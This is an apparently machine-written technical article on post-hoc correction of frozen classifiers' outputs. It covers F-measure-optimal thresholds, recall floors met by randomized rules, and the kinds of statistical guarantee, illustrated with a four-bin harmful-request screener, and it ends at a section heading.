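# What Post-Hoc Output Correction Can Guarantee About Frozen Models

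## What is post-hoc correction, and what counts as a guarantee?

Post-hoc correction changes the decisions made from a trained machine-learning model's outputs without changing the model. A hospital whose diagnostic model misses too many tumors can lower the score at which a scan goes to a second reader. A company can put a filter behind a chatbot to block replies that match a list. In both cases, a separate rule, the corrector, turns the same output into a different decision. Engineers also call this post-processing. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, describes it as wrapping a predictor in a larger algorithm, without trying to understand or modify the predictor, so that the combination satisfies a statistical guarantee that the predictor alone may lack.

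A model is frozen when its weights, the numbers learned in training, can no longer change and users can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The main alternative to correcting such a model is to build the requirement into training from the start, which is possible only if someone can still train the model.

### Why weights stay fixed

Frozen models often belong to someone else. A customer of a closed commercial model sends requests over the internet and receives text, and the vendor decides whether anyone outside the company may adjust the model. Customers' options for doing so have been shrinking. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to organizations that had never used it. From January 6, 2027, even active customers cannot start new training jobs, though the models they have already tuned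 will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

A frozen model can still be retired, and a correction fitted to its scores may not suit its successor. OpenAI, for example, gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Hulsman states explicitly that every guarantee in the thesis is conditional on one fixed predictor.

Another reason to use post-hoc correction is that it can take less work than retraining. Moving a threshold requires a labeled sample and a search over one number, while retraining requires data, computing time and a new round of tests, and can disturb behavior that used to work.

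In regulated fields, an authority may already have examined the model. Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have to file a new application when a software change could significantly alter safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can avoid repeated filings by describing in advance the changes it plans and how it will test them. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, changes within it need no further submission. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but that text predates an amendment to the article by a later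 law, the Digital Omnibus.

These rules also apply to the corrector, because changing a threshold can affect a device's safety just as changing the weights can. In *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study predictors that nobody can retrain after deployment, and note that output correction still requires validation and change control. If correction reduces the work, it does so because the component to validate is much smaller.

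### A screener with four scores

Suppose a frozen screener gives each request to a chatbot a score, which is an estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. There are 800 requests, 200 of them harmful, and the screener produces only four different scores.

| Bin | Score | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
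| D | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 380 |

These scores are calibrated, which means they match observed frequencies. Of the 100 requests with a score of 0.9, exactly 90 are harmful, and in bin D, 20 of the 400 requests (5%) are harmful. Real scores rarely match frequencies this exactly. The 800 requests stand for the whole population, so the shares are exact, unless there is a reason to treat the requests as a sample.

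The simplest correction is a cut-off, a rule that flags every request at or above some score.

| Bins flagged | Requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A+B | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A+B+C | 400 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the rule flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but lowers precision. A behavioral constraint limits how often the system does something. For example, it might require the system to miss at most 10% of harmful requests, which is a recall floor of 0.90. Flagging A, B and C meets that floor exactly, but it flags 220 harmless requests along with 180 harmful ones.

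### Why F1 is not an average over examples

Recall and precision both come from the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each prediction. With two classes it has four entries. When the rule flags A and B, there are 140 true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), 60 false negatives (FN, harmful and passed), 60 false positives (FP, harmless and flagged) and 540 true negatives (TN, harmless and passed). Dividing each by 800 turns the counts into probabilities, the form that theorists prefer. In these terms

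recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The F-measure combines the two into one number:

F_β = (1 + β²)·TP / ((1 + β²)·TP + β²·FN + FP)

A β above 1 gives misses more weight than false alarms, and a β below 1 does the reverse. With β = 1, the formula becomes F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is an average over examples, so each mistake lowers it by 1/800, whatever happens to the other 799 requests. The effect of a mistake on F1 depends on the screener's other decisions. Flagging only bin A gives an F1 of 180/300, or 0.60, and flagging A, B and C gives 360/600, which is also 0.60. If each rule flags one more harmless request, from bin D, F1 falls to 180/301 under the narrow rule, a loss of about 0.0020, and to 360/601 under the wide rule, a loss of about 0.0010. The same mistake lowers F1 about twice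 as much under the narrow rule. No fixed penalty for each error can produce this difference, because in an average each example contributes an amount that depends on that example alone.

Measures of this sort are non-decomposable. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies them as arbitrary functions of the confusion matrix that can serve as objectives or constraints. Recall is a borderline case. Its denominator, the number of harmful requests, is the same for every rule, so once that number is known, recall is an average over the harmful requests. Precision instead divides by the number of flagged requests, which depends on the rule. A recall floor still makes the decisions interdependent, because whether one doubtful request may pass depends on how many harmful ones the rule lets through elsewhere.

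To maximize accuracy, an operator can consider each request separately and flag it when its probability of harm exceeds one half. But under an F-measure or a recall floor, whether to flag a request scored 0.2 depends on the rest of the population. With two classes, the operator usually searches for a single threshold. The search becomes much harder with many classes. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that n classes can require as many as n² parameters, and that searching them all takes time exponential in n².

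### What reaches the corrector

A corrector can use only the information it receives. At the lowest level it receives labels, such as "flag" or "pass", and at the next it receives scores. At the third level it also receives internal representations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between the input and the score. At the highest level it receives the input itself and can run a different model on it. Each level determines the ones below it, because the label is computed from the score, the score from the representation and the representation from the input. Pham and colleagues rely on this dependence when they assume that everything a corrector may read, including any representation inside the frozen model, is a function of what the model observed.

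The screener example shows how much the two lowest levels differ. Suppose that the vendor returns only labels, "flag" for bins A and B and "pass" for the rest. The corrector then has 200 flagged requests and 600 passed requests, 60 of which are harmful. To reach a recall of 0.90, it has to catch 40 of those 60. It cannot tell bin C from bin D, so it has to flag two thirds of the passed requests at random. On average, it ends with 600 flagged requests, 180 of them harmful, for a precision of 0.30. With scores, it reaches the same recall with 400 flags, which raises precision to 0.45 and avoids 200 false alarms.

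Research on AI auditing classifies access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, from grey-box access to some internal quantities and white-box access to everything, including the ability to fine-tune. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories. Scores and representations both count as grey-box access, although the difference between them can be large for a corrector. Fine-tuning, which white-box access allows, changes the weights, so the model would no longer be frozen. Auditors also write their own test inputs, whereas a corrector at the end of a processing chain may never receive the request that started it.

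Scores are becoming scarce for language models. The nearest equivalent of a classifier's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) records which closed models return these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens per position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five per position, only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered log-probabilities, but Gemini 3.0 Pro did not. Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. Vendors have a motive to withhold log-probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues observe.

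A user who can see only a model's text output can still ask it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers tend to be too high. Hsiao tested ten models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source. Adding a warning about overconfidence to the prompt reduced calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, for all ten. For GPT-4.1, the error fell from 11.2% to 4.0%. A text-only interface can therefore sometimes supply a usable score, but the operator has to measure how usable it is on labeled data for the task.

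### Four meanings of "guaranteed"

Suppose a vendor advertises a corrector with a guarantee that the screener will miss at most 10% of harmful requests. This could mean at least four things, which differ greatly in what they leave unguaranteed.

A guarantee may mean consistency, which is when the method's rule converges to the best rule that satisfies the constraint as the amount of data grows without limit. Narasimhan and colleagues prove results of this type, with rates of convergence, for methods that adjust the output of an already trained probability model. Consistency matters because a method without it can settle on the wrong rule however much data it receives. But consistency alone does not bound how far a rule fitted to 500 examples may be from the best one.

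A bound on the expected error does hold at finite sample sizes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, a method for setting thresholds on held-out labeled data, prove a bound of the form

E[loss on a new case] ≤ α

where α is a level the user picks. The expectation runs over the new case and also over the calibration data, the labeled examples that set the threshold. Averaging over the calibration data hides a good deal. In one of their experiments the model marks polyps in images of the gut, the loss is the share of polyp pixels missed, and α is 0.10. They drew 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The miss rate averaged 0.0987, just as the theorem requires, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results followed roughly a bell curve, some 45% of the splits ended above the limit. Part of that spread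 is noise from the test images, but the point stands that an operator calibrates once and then lives with that draw.

A high-probability bound is about the single draw. It has the form

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the true error rate of the rule that came out of calibration and δ is a small chance of failure, say 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) puts the remaining risk plainly: the error rate can exceed α only when the calibration set is a bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. The literature has several names for the idea. Hulsman writes of tolerance regions, a term from classical statistics, and *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) of a "calibration-conditional certificate". The bound does not require a good model, or even one trained on relevant data. According to *Distribution-Free,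 Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), the only requirement on the data is that the calibration examples and the later cases come from the same distribution.

Either bound implies a weaker version of the other. Hulsman shows that if the error rate stays below ε with probability 1 − δ, the expected error is at most ε + δ − εδ. With a limit of 10% and a failure chance of 5%, that comes to 14.5%. The bound obtained in the opposite direction can be much weaker. If the expected error is at most 10%, Markov's inequality shows only that the true error rate has at most a 50% chance of reaching 20%. Buyers therefore need to know which bound a percentage refers to, and the answer may differ within one product. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for machine-written medical summaries, applies conformal risk control to hallucinated content. For omissions, where it has two settings to choose instead of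 one, it uses Learn-Then-Test, which gives a high-probability bound.

Neither bound covers any particular request. Hulsman distinguishes average coverage from the much stronger requirement that the error rate hold for every possible input, and reports that for numerical predictions no method can meet this requirement with finite prediction sets unless it makes further assumptions. An average guarantee can still allow a large share of corrections to be harmful. Pham and colleagues' method replaces a frozen model's prediction only when a learned score passes a threshold, and it bounds the probability that it both intervenes and does more than a tolerated amount of harm. If that bound is 5% and the method intervenes in 10% of cases, half of its interventions could exceed the tolerated harm without violating the guarantee. Pham and colleagues state that the bound does not certify any individual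 correction.

The remaining kind of guarantee is a rule that every output obeys, such as "Every request with a score of 0.5 or more goes to a human reviewer." A few lines of code can enforce this rule without calibration data or δ. Rules are harder to enforce when a program can't check them directly. To ensure that no harmful request passes, a corrector that receives only scores would have to flag all 800 requests, because bin D contains 20 harmful requests among 400 with identical scores. Similarly, in text generation, software can enforce a format on every reply far more easily than it can enforce truth.

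A recall floor of 0.90 is statistical in this sense. Flagging A, B and C catches 180 of 200, which is enough to prove that the floor is met if the 800 requests are the whole population. If they are only a sample, the true recall could be 0.87 or 0.93, so the same cut-off may not be good enough. To assess a claim that a corrector enforces a constraint, we therefore have to ask whether the corrector can meet the constraint with the information it receives and, separately, whether its operator can prove that it has.

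## Which adjustment of a frozen score is best for the F-measure?

Suppose the operator of the screener has no recall floor to meet and only wants the highest F1. The scores are calibrated and the four bins make up the whole population, so nothing has to be estimated. The best rule is a cut-off on the score, and its position depends on the highest F1 that can be achieved. The proof builds on a simpler problem in which each kind of mistake has a fixed penalty.

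### When every mistake has a fixed price

Let L_ij be the cost of predicting class j when the true class is i, and let P(Y = i | x) be the probability that the frozen model gives to class i for input x. Predicting j then costs, on average,

Σ_i P(Y = i | x) · L_ij

and the best rule picks the class j with the smallest sum. No other rule can do better, because the total cost is an average over inputs and the decision on one input does not change the cost of another. This is the cost-sensitive plug-in rule. It takes the model's probabilities as if they were true and "plugs them in".

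Suppose a filter sorts messages into harmless, spam and dangerous, and gives one message the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every mistake has a penalty of 1, except that calling a dangerous message harmless has a penalty of 10. The average penalty is then 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 for predicting "harmless", 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for "dangerous", and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for "spam". The rule picks "spam", although "harmless" is twice as likely.

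With two classes the rule becomes a threshold. Let a miss cost a, let a false alarm cost b, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If η is the probability that a request is harmful, passing it costs aη on average and flagging it costs b(1 − η). Flagging is cheaper when

η > b / (a + b)

which Tasche (2018), in *A plug-in approach to maximising precision at the top*, gives as the classical result. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25 and the screener should flag bins A and B. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 0.10 and bin C joins them.

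### Why the F1 threshold is half the best F1

F1 has no fixed prices, but it has a convenient form. The denominator 2·TP + FN + FP is the share of requests that are harmful, π, plus the share that the rule flags, v. So

F1 = 2·TP / (π + v)

If any rule flags one more group of requests, the numerator of F1 grows by 2mη and the denominator by m, where m is the group's share of all requests and η is the fraction of the group that is harmful. The new F1 therefore lies between the old F1 and 2η. It rises if η is more than half the old F1 and falls if η is less.

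| Bin added | Twice its score | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The best F1 is 0.70, and half of it is 0.35. Bins A and B score above 0.35, and bins C and D score below it.

Adding bins one at a time does not rule out some cleverer combination. To do that, call the highest achievable value F*. Every rule satisfies 2·TP / (π + v) ≤ F*, and multiplying out gives

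2·TP − F*·v ≤ F*·π

with equality only for the best rules. Since the right-hand side is the same for every rule, maximizing F1 amounts to maximizing the left-hand side, which is an ordinary average over requests. Flagging a request with probability η contributes 2η − F* to it, and passing the request contributes nothing. The best rule therefore flags every request with η above F*/2 and passes every request with η below it. A request exactly at F*/2 can go either way.

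This also shows how heavily F1 penalizes each kind of error. The penalty is 2 − F* for a miss and F* for a false alarm. For the screener, these are 1.3 and 0.7, and the threshold 0.7 / (1.3 + 0.7) is again 0.35. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves this equivalence for any ratio of two averages. It also shows that dividing a rule's shortfall on the weighted problem by the rule's own denominator gives its shortfall on the metric. If the screener flags A, B and C, then 2·TP − 0.7v is 0.10, against a maximum of 0.175. Dividing the shortfall of 0.075 by π + v, which is 0.75, gives 0.10, the gap between the rule's F1 of 0.60 and the maximum of 0.70.

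In *Optimizing F-Measures*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) proved that for any F-measure no rule beats the best threshold on the true probabilities. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the value F*/2 for that threshold by working out when adding a small range of scores to the flagged set raises F1. Their version for scores that are not probabilities compares the odds of harm at a given score with TP / (TP + FN + FP), the Jaccard index of the best rule.

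Ye and colleagues also proved that a score can be useless as a probability and still support the best rule, as long as it ranks inputs in the same order as the true probabilities. The operator then cannot use F*/2 directly as the cut-off, but a search over cut-offs on labeled data will find the equivalent point on the model's scale.

Some search is necessary because F* is unknown until the best rule is found. One can try every cut-off, or start from any rule and repeatedly reset the threshold to half the current F1. For example, flagging only bin A gives an F1 of 0.60, so the threshold becomes 0.30 and bin B is flagged too. F1 is now 0.70, so the threshold becomes 0.35. The search stops there because the new threshold doesn't change which bins are flagged.

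*Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows that tuning the threshold can raise F1 but cannot correct a bad ranking. On 100,000 examples from an artificial, highly imbalanced distribution, where the best possible F1 is 67.5%, the best of the classifiers tested reached 58.0% without tuning. With tuning, two kinds of support vector machine reached 67.5%, but logistic regression reached only 56.5% because its scores could not follow the curved shape of the true probabilities.

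Mao and colleagues make a related criticism of threshold methods. They show that the best linear classifier for an F-measure can have a very different orientation from the one standard training produces, so moving the latter's threshold is not enough. This is a reason to train differently where possible. If the model is frozen and its higher scores mean higher probabilities, a threshold is still the best use of those scores.

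### A good F1 can be bad behavior

The threshold F*/2 cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls as the model gets worse. A poor model should therefore flag requests on weaker evidence than a good one. Lipton and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a model gives every request the same score, flagging every request maximizes expected F1, however rare the positive class is. If the screener gave all 800 requests a score of 0.25, its best F1 would be 0.40, which it would reach only by flagging all of them.

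Lipton and colleagues considered a system that assigns subject labels to biomedical articles from a set of 26,853, with the goal of maximizing F1 averaged over labels. If the features that predict a rare label disappear from the data, the best policy by this measure is to assign that label frequently. They call this behavior "far from desirable".

The screener has the opposite problem, because the rule with the best F1 catches only 70% of harmful requests. An operator who cares more about misses can choose F2, which weights recall more heavily. F2 is 0.50 for A; 0.70 for A and B; 0.75 for A, B and C; and 0.625 for all four bins. The rule with the best F2 has a recall of 0.90, but this depends on how these bins happen to fall, and choosing β does not guarantee any particular recall.

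### Other metrics

The argument for F1 used only the fact that F1 is one linear expression in TP and v divided by another. In 2014, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, solved the whole family. Write the metric as

M = (c₀ + c₁·TP + c₂·v) / (d₀ + d₁·TP + d₂·v)

and let M* be its highest achievable value. The best threshold is

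(d₂·M* − c₂) / (c₁ − d₁·M*)

provided that c₁ is larger than d₁·M*. If it is smaller, the best rule flags the requests below the threshold. For F1, c₁ is 2, d₂ is 1, and c₂ and d₁ are zero, which gives M*/2 again.

| Metric | Best threshold | For the screener | Bins to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 0.50 | A (B is a tie) |
| Average of recall and true negative rate | π | 0.25 | A, B |
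| F1 | F1*/2 | 0.35 | A, B |
| F2 | F2*/5 | 0.15 | A, B, C |
| Jaccard index J | J*/(1 + J*) | 0.35 | A, B |
| Precision | best precision | 0.90 | A |
| Recall | 0 | 0 | all |

The true negative rate is the share of harmless requests that the rule passes. Koyejo and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial problem with ten possible inputs, where they could try all 1,024 ways of flagging or passing them. The best rule matched the formula's predicted threshold for each of the four metrics they plotted.

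Some common metrics fall outside this family, such as the G-mean, which is the square root of recall times the true negative rate, and the H-mean, which is the harmonic mean of the same two rates. For these metrics, the losses L_ij are the slopes of the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the metric at the best achievable confusion matrix. Each slope measures how much the metric changes for each additional error of one kind. Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2018), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, describe the losses as the gradient of the metric at the optimum.

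Narasimhan and colleagues, extending conference work from 2015, state the general theorem for any number of classes. If the metric is a ratio of linear functions with a positive denominator, there is a loss matrix L* for which every optimal rule is also optimal for the metric. The same holds for any bounded, differentiable metric that improves as correct predictions increase and never improves as errors increase, provided the class probabilities vary continuously over the population. This means that no single value accounts for a positive share of the inputs. Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal had proved the two-class version under a similar condition in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (2014).

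The screener violates the condition because its 800 requests share only four scores, and no cut-off gives the best possible H-mean. Flagging bins A and B gives a recall of 0.70, a true negative rate of 0.90 and an H-mean of 0.7875. Adding all 200 requests in bin C lowers the H-mean to 0.7435, but adding 37 of them, chosen at random, raises it to 0.7898.

The loss matrix still exists in this case, and at the exact optimum its losses put the threshold at 0.20, the score of bin C. Flagging all, some or none of bin C then gives the same loss, but the three choices give different H-means. The loss matrix therefore no longer determines the rule by itself, and the operator also has to know what share of the tied requests to flag.

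F1 avoids this problem because flagging part of a bin moves F1 only part of the way toward its value for the whole bin, so flagging all or none of the bin is always at least as good. The screener's G-mean happens to avoid it too, and the best rule for the G-mean flags exactly A and B. Ties are rare when a neural network returns a score with many decimals, but common when the score is a grade from 1 to 5 or a whole-number confidence.

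### Many classes, and a fixed number of labels

With two classes, there are at most N + 1 cut-offs worth trying on N labeled examples. With n classes, the loss matrix has n² entries, so trying ten values for each would take up to a billion combinations for three classes and 10^100 for ten.

The theorem leads to a faster method, because the problem is easy to solve for any one set of loss weights. For a ratio of linear functions, Narasimhan and colleagues use bisection. The algorithm guesses the best achievable value of the metric, computes the corresponding loss weights, finds the plug-in rule for those weights and checks whether the guess was too high or too low. Each guess halves the remaining range, so ten guesses narrow it about a thousandfold, whatever the number of classes.

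For metrics that are smooth and concave in the confusion matrix, Ramaswamy and colleagues use a version of the Frank–Wolfe method. It starts from an initial rule. Each round uses the metric's slopes at the current rule's confusion matrix as weights, finds the plug-in rule for those weights, and mixes a share of it into the current rule. After enough rounds, the mixture approaches the best rule, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of classes. The final rule picks at random among several plug-in rules. G-mean and H-mean must be smoothed first. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is neither concave nor a single ratio of linear functions, so neither guarantee covers it.

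Sometimes the number of flags is fixed in advance, for example when reviewers can read only 150 of the 800 requests. Precision and recall then no longer conflict, because both rise with the number of harmful requests among the 150. Tasche proves that the best rule flags the highest scores first and chooses at random within the bin that would exceed the limit. The screener would flag all of bin A and half of bin B, catching 115 harmful requests on average.

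A harder version arises when a system must attach exactly k labels to every item and the goal is a high F1 averaged over labels. This is an example of a macro-at-k metric. The tangent-plane argument still works. The value of giving an item label j is proportional to

(2η_j − F_j) / (π_j + v_j)

where η_j is the probability that the label applies. The other terms describe label j under the best rule: F_j is its F1, π_j is the share of items to which it truly applies, and v_j is the share that receive it. The rule gives each item the k labels with the highest values.

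These need not be the k most probable labels. A common label with η = 0.5, an F1 of 0.8 and π + v = 0.6 has a value of 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A rare label with η = 0.1, an F1 of 0.1 and π + v = 0.02 has a value of 0.1 / 0.02, or 5. The rare label ranks higher although it is one-fifth as likely to be correct, because one more correct use raises its F1 so much. This metric is therefore a poor choice for an operator who wants each item's labels to be mostly correct.

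### F1 of the population or of a batch

So far, F1 has been calculated over the population, by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all requests and then taking the ratio once. It can also mean a rule's average F1 over many test sets of a fixed size. In *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited*, Dembczyński, Kotłowski and colleagues (2017) call the first quantity population utility and the second expected test utility, and they credit Ye and colleagues with first making the distinction explicit. The two are equal for accuracy but differ for F1, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

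Suppose a batch contains two requests, each with a 0.2 probability of being harmful. The population threshold of 0.35 passes both. If the operator flags both instead, there is a 32% chance that exactly one is harmful, which gives an F1 of 2/3, and a 4% chance that both are, which gives an F1 of 1. The expected F1 is about 0.25. Passing both gives an F1 of 0 if either request is harmful and 0/0 if neither is, so the best choice depends on how the software scores 0/0. Flagging both is best if 0/0 counts as 0, but if it counts as 1, passing both is best, with an expected F1 of 0.64.

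In *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues (2015) prove that for a large class of metrics, even on a small batch, the best choice is to flag the k highest-scoring inputs for some k. For a batch of n inputs, that leaves n + 1 candidates instead of 2ⁿ. But the best k depends on the whole batch. Lipton and colleagues describe an input with a probability of 0.1, which the best rule flags when it has the highest score in its batch. In a large batch where every other input has a probability of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 1/3 and the same input is not flagged.

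The difference shrinks as batches grow. Ye and colleagues proved this for F-measures, assuming that the probabilities are known and have no ties. Dembczyński and colleagues extended the result to metrics that change at most in proportion to small changes in TP, v and π. For these metrics, which include the F-measures, the Jaccard index and the G-mean, the gap between the two quantities at any fixed threshold on the true probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Precision is excluded because its denominator is the flagged share alone, so one more flag can change it drastically when a rule flags almost nothing. Dembczyński and colleagues construct a case in which the two approaches lead to different results on a test set of modest size.

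In practice, the gap for F1 is often too small to matter. Computing the expected F1 of a batch exactly takes time that grows with the square of the batch size. Dembczyński and colleagues compared this with a shortcut that puts the expected counts into the ordinary F1 formula. On seven datasets with 220 to 27,824 test examples, the two methods' resulting F1 scores differed by less than 0.001.

Which meaning to use depends mainly on when the decisions must be made. A screener in front of a chatbot must decide on each request as it arrives, before seeing the rest of the day's traffic, so it needs a fixed population threshold. A team reviewing yesterday's logs can score the whole batch before deciding, so it can use the batch method. That method assumes the model's probabilities are correct, while a threshold search checks its choice against labeled examples. In experiments by Ye and colleagues,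 the batch method seemed better at handling rare classes in small datasets when the probability model was good, and the tuned threshold did better when the model was wrong.

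## How is a recall floor enforced, and why may the rule have to be random?

Suppose the screener must catch at least 80% of harmful requests with as few false alarms as possible. Flagging bins A and B gives a recall of only 70%, with 60 false alarms. Adding all of bin C raises recall to 90% but increases false alarms to 220. The best rule flags A, B and a random half of C. On average it catches 160 harmful requests, which is exactly 80%, and raises 140 false alarms. That is 80 fewer than the best deterministic rule, which must treat all requests with the same score the same way.

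### The set of achievable confusion matrices

We can see why by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are the number of false alarms and the number of harmful requests caught. These two numbers determine the whole confusion matrix, because the screener always faces 200 harmful and 600 harmless requests. Flagging bins A and B gives the point (60, 140), and flagging A, B and C gives (220, 180). A deterministic rule flags or passes each of the four bins as a whole, so there are 16 such rules and 16 points.

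Randomized rules fill the space between these points. Suppose that for each request the operator applies rule h₁ with probability γ and rule h₂ otherwise. Each entry of the resulting confusion matrix is

C_ij[h] = γ·C_ij[h₁] + (1 − γ)·C_ij[h₂]

where C_ij is the probability that a request belongs to class i and the rule predicts class j. The mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two points, and varying γ from 0 to 1 covers the whole line. A set that contains the line between any two of its points is convex, so Narasimhan and colleagues need only this argument to prove that the achievable confusion matrices form a convex set. It works for any number of classes and for any model, good or bad. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting* (2021) applies it to the diagonal entries alone, which hold the correct predictions.

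For the screener, the set is a polygon with eight corners. Five are the cut-offs, including the rule that flags nothing and the rule that flags everything. The other three flag the lowest scores first. The remaining eight deterministic rules, such as flagging A and C but not B, lie inside the polygon, and for each one, some mixture of cut-offs does better.

A recall floor of 0.80 removes every point with fewer than 160 harmful requests caught. The cut is a straight line, so the remaining region is still convex. The line crosses the edge between (60, 140) and (220, 180) at its midpoint, (140, 160), which becomes a new corner. No deterministic rule reaches that corner. Only three deterministic rules meet the floor: flagging everything; flagging A, B and C; and flagging A, B and D, which catches 160 harmful requests with 440 false alarms.

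A precision floor is also a linear constraint, because precision ≥ 0.60 is the same as TP ≥ 0.60·(TP + FP). Several constraints can be impossible to meet together. For example, the best precision at a recall of 0.80 is 160/300, or 0.53, so no rule on these scores can meet both a recall floor of 0.80 and a precision floor of 0.60.

### The price of a miss

We can prove that 140 false alarms is the minimum by assigning a penalty of 1 to each false alarm and 4 to each miss. The threshold that minimizes the total penalty is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20, which is the score of bin C. Flagging A and B gives a total of 4·60 + 60 = 300, and flagging A, B and C gives 4·20 + 220 = 300. Flagging A, B and any share of C gives the same total, and no rule has a lower one. A rule that meets the floor has at most 40 misses, which contribute at most 160 to its total, so it must have at least 140 false alarms.

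If catching one harmful request is weighted the same as avoiding 4 false alarms, the operator is indifferent between flagging bin C and not flagging it, so the recall floor determines how much of it to flag. This weight of 4 is also the slope of the polygon's edge, since going from 140 to 180 harmful requests caught adds 160 false alarms. The weight changes as the floor rises.

| Recall floor | Bin flagged in part | False alarms per extra harmful request caught |
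|---|---|---|
| up to 0.45 | A | 0.11 |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | B | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | C | 4 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | D | 19 |

Statisticians know this rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the test that detects the most true cases while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The test computes each observation's likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among true cases divided by its frequency among the others. It flags everything above some cut-off and chooses at random among observations exactly at the cut-off. For bin C the ratio is (40/200) / (160/600) = 0.75. A higher score always means a higher ratio, so a cut-off on the score gives the same rule as a cut-off on the ratio. The lemma maximizes recall under a cap on false alarms, whereas the operator minimizes false alarms at a fixed recall, but the solutions to both problems lie on the same edge of the polygon.

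The random rule meets the floor on average, but not on every pass through the data. If the operator tosses a fair coin for each request in bin C, the number of harmful requests caught there averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 3. On about 44% of passes, the rule catches fewer than 20, and recall over those 800 requests falls below 0.80. To meet the floor on every batch, the operator must flag somewhat more than half of the bin.

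### How many rules must the mixture contain?

With n classes, the confusion matrix has d = n² entries. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that an optimal rule is a random mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic rules, provided that the metric and the constraints are continuous and bounded and that some rule meets the constraints. Each deterministic rule in the mixture is a cost-sensitive plug-in rule with its own loss matrix.

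The proof uses the fact that the set is convex, closed and bounded. Such a set contains a best point that satisfies the constraints, and every point in it is a mixture of its corners. By Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 corners are enough in d dimensions. In a polygon, for example, every point lies in a triangle formed by three of the corners. Each corner can be reached by a plug-in rule with the right loss weights.

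Only the quantities that appear in the metric and the constraints count toward d. With n classes, the G-mean with a precision floor for one class depends on 2n − 1 quantities, so ten classes need a mixture of at most 20 rules instead of 101. The screener has two free numbers, so it needs at most three rules, and the recall floor needs only two because the best point lies on an edge.

When the class probabilities vary continuously over the population, a mixture of two deterministic rules is always enough. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) derives this from the convexity of the set of achievable confusion matrices. Any straight line through the best matrix leaves the set at two boundary points, so the best matrix is a mixture of those two. Continuity ensures that each of the two is the confusion matrix of some deterministic cost-sensitive rule.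 The paper also proves that the best matrix minimizes some weighted sum of errors exactly when it lies on the boundary.

If the model's scores are continuously distributed, a recall floor with two classes doesn't require a random rule, because some threshold gives a recall of exactly 0.80. Other constraints can still require one. For example, equalized odds requires the same error rates in two groups, which can force one group to a point in the interior of the set of error rates it can achieve.

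### An algorithm that adjusts prices

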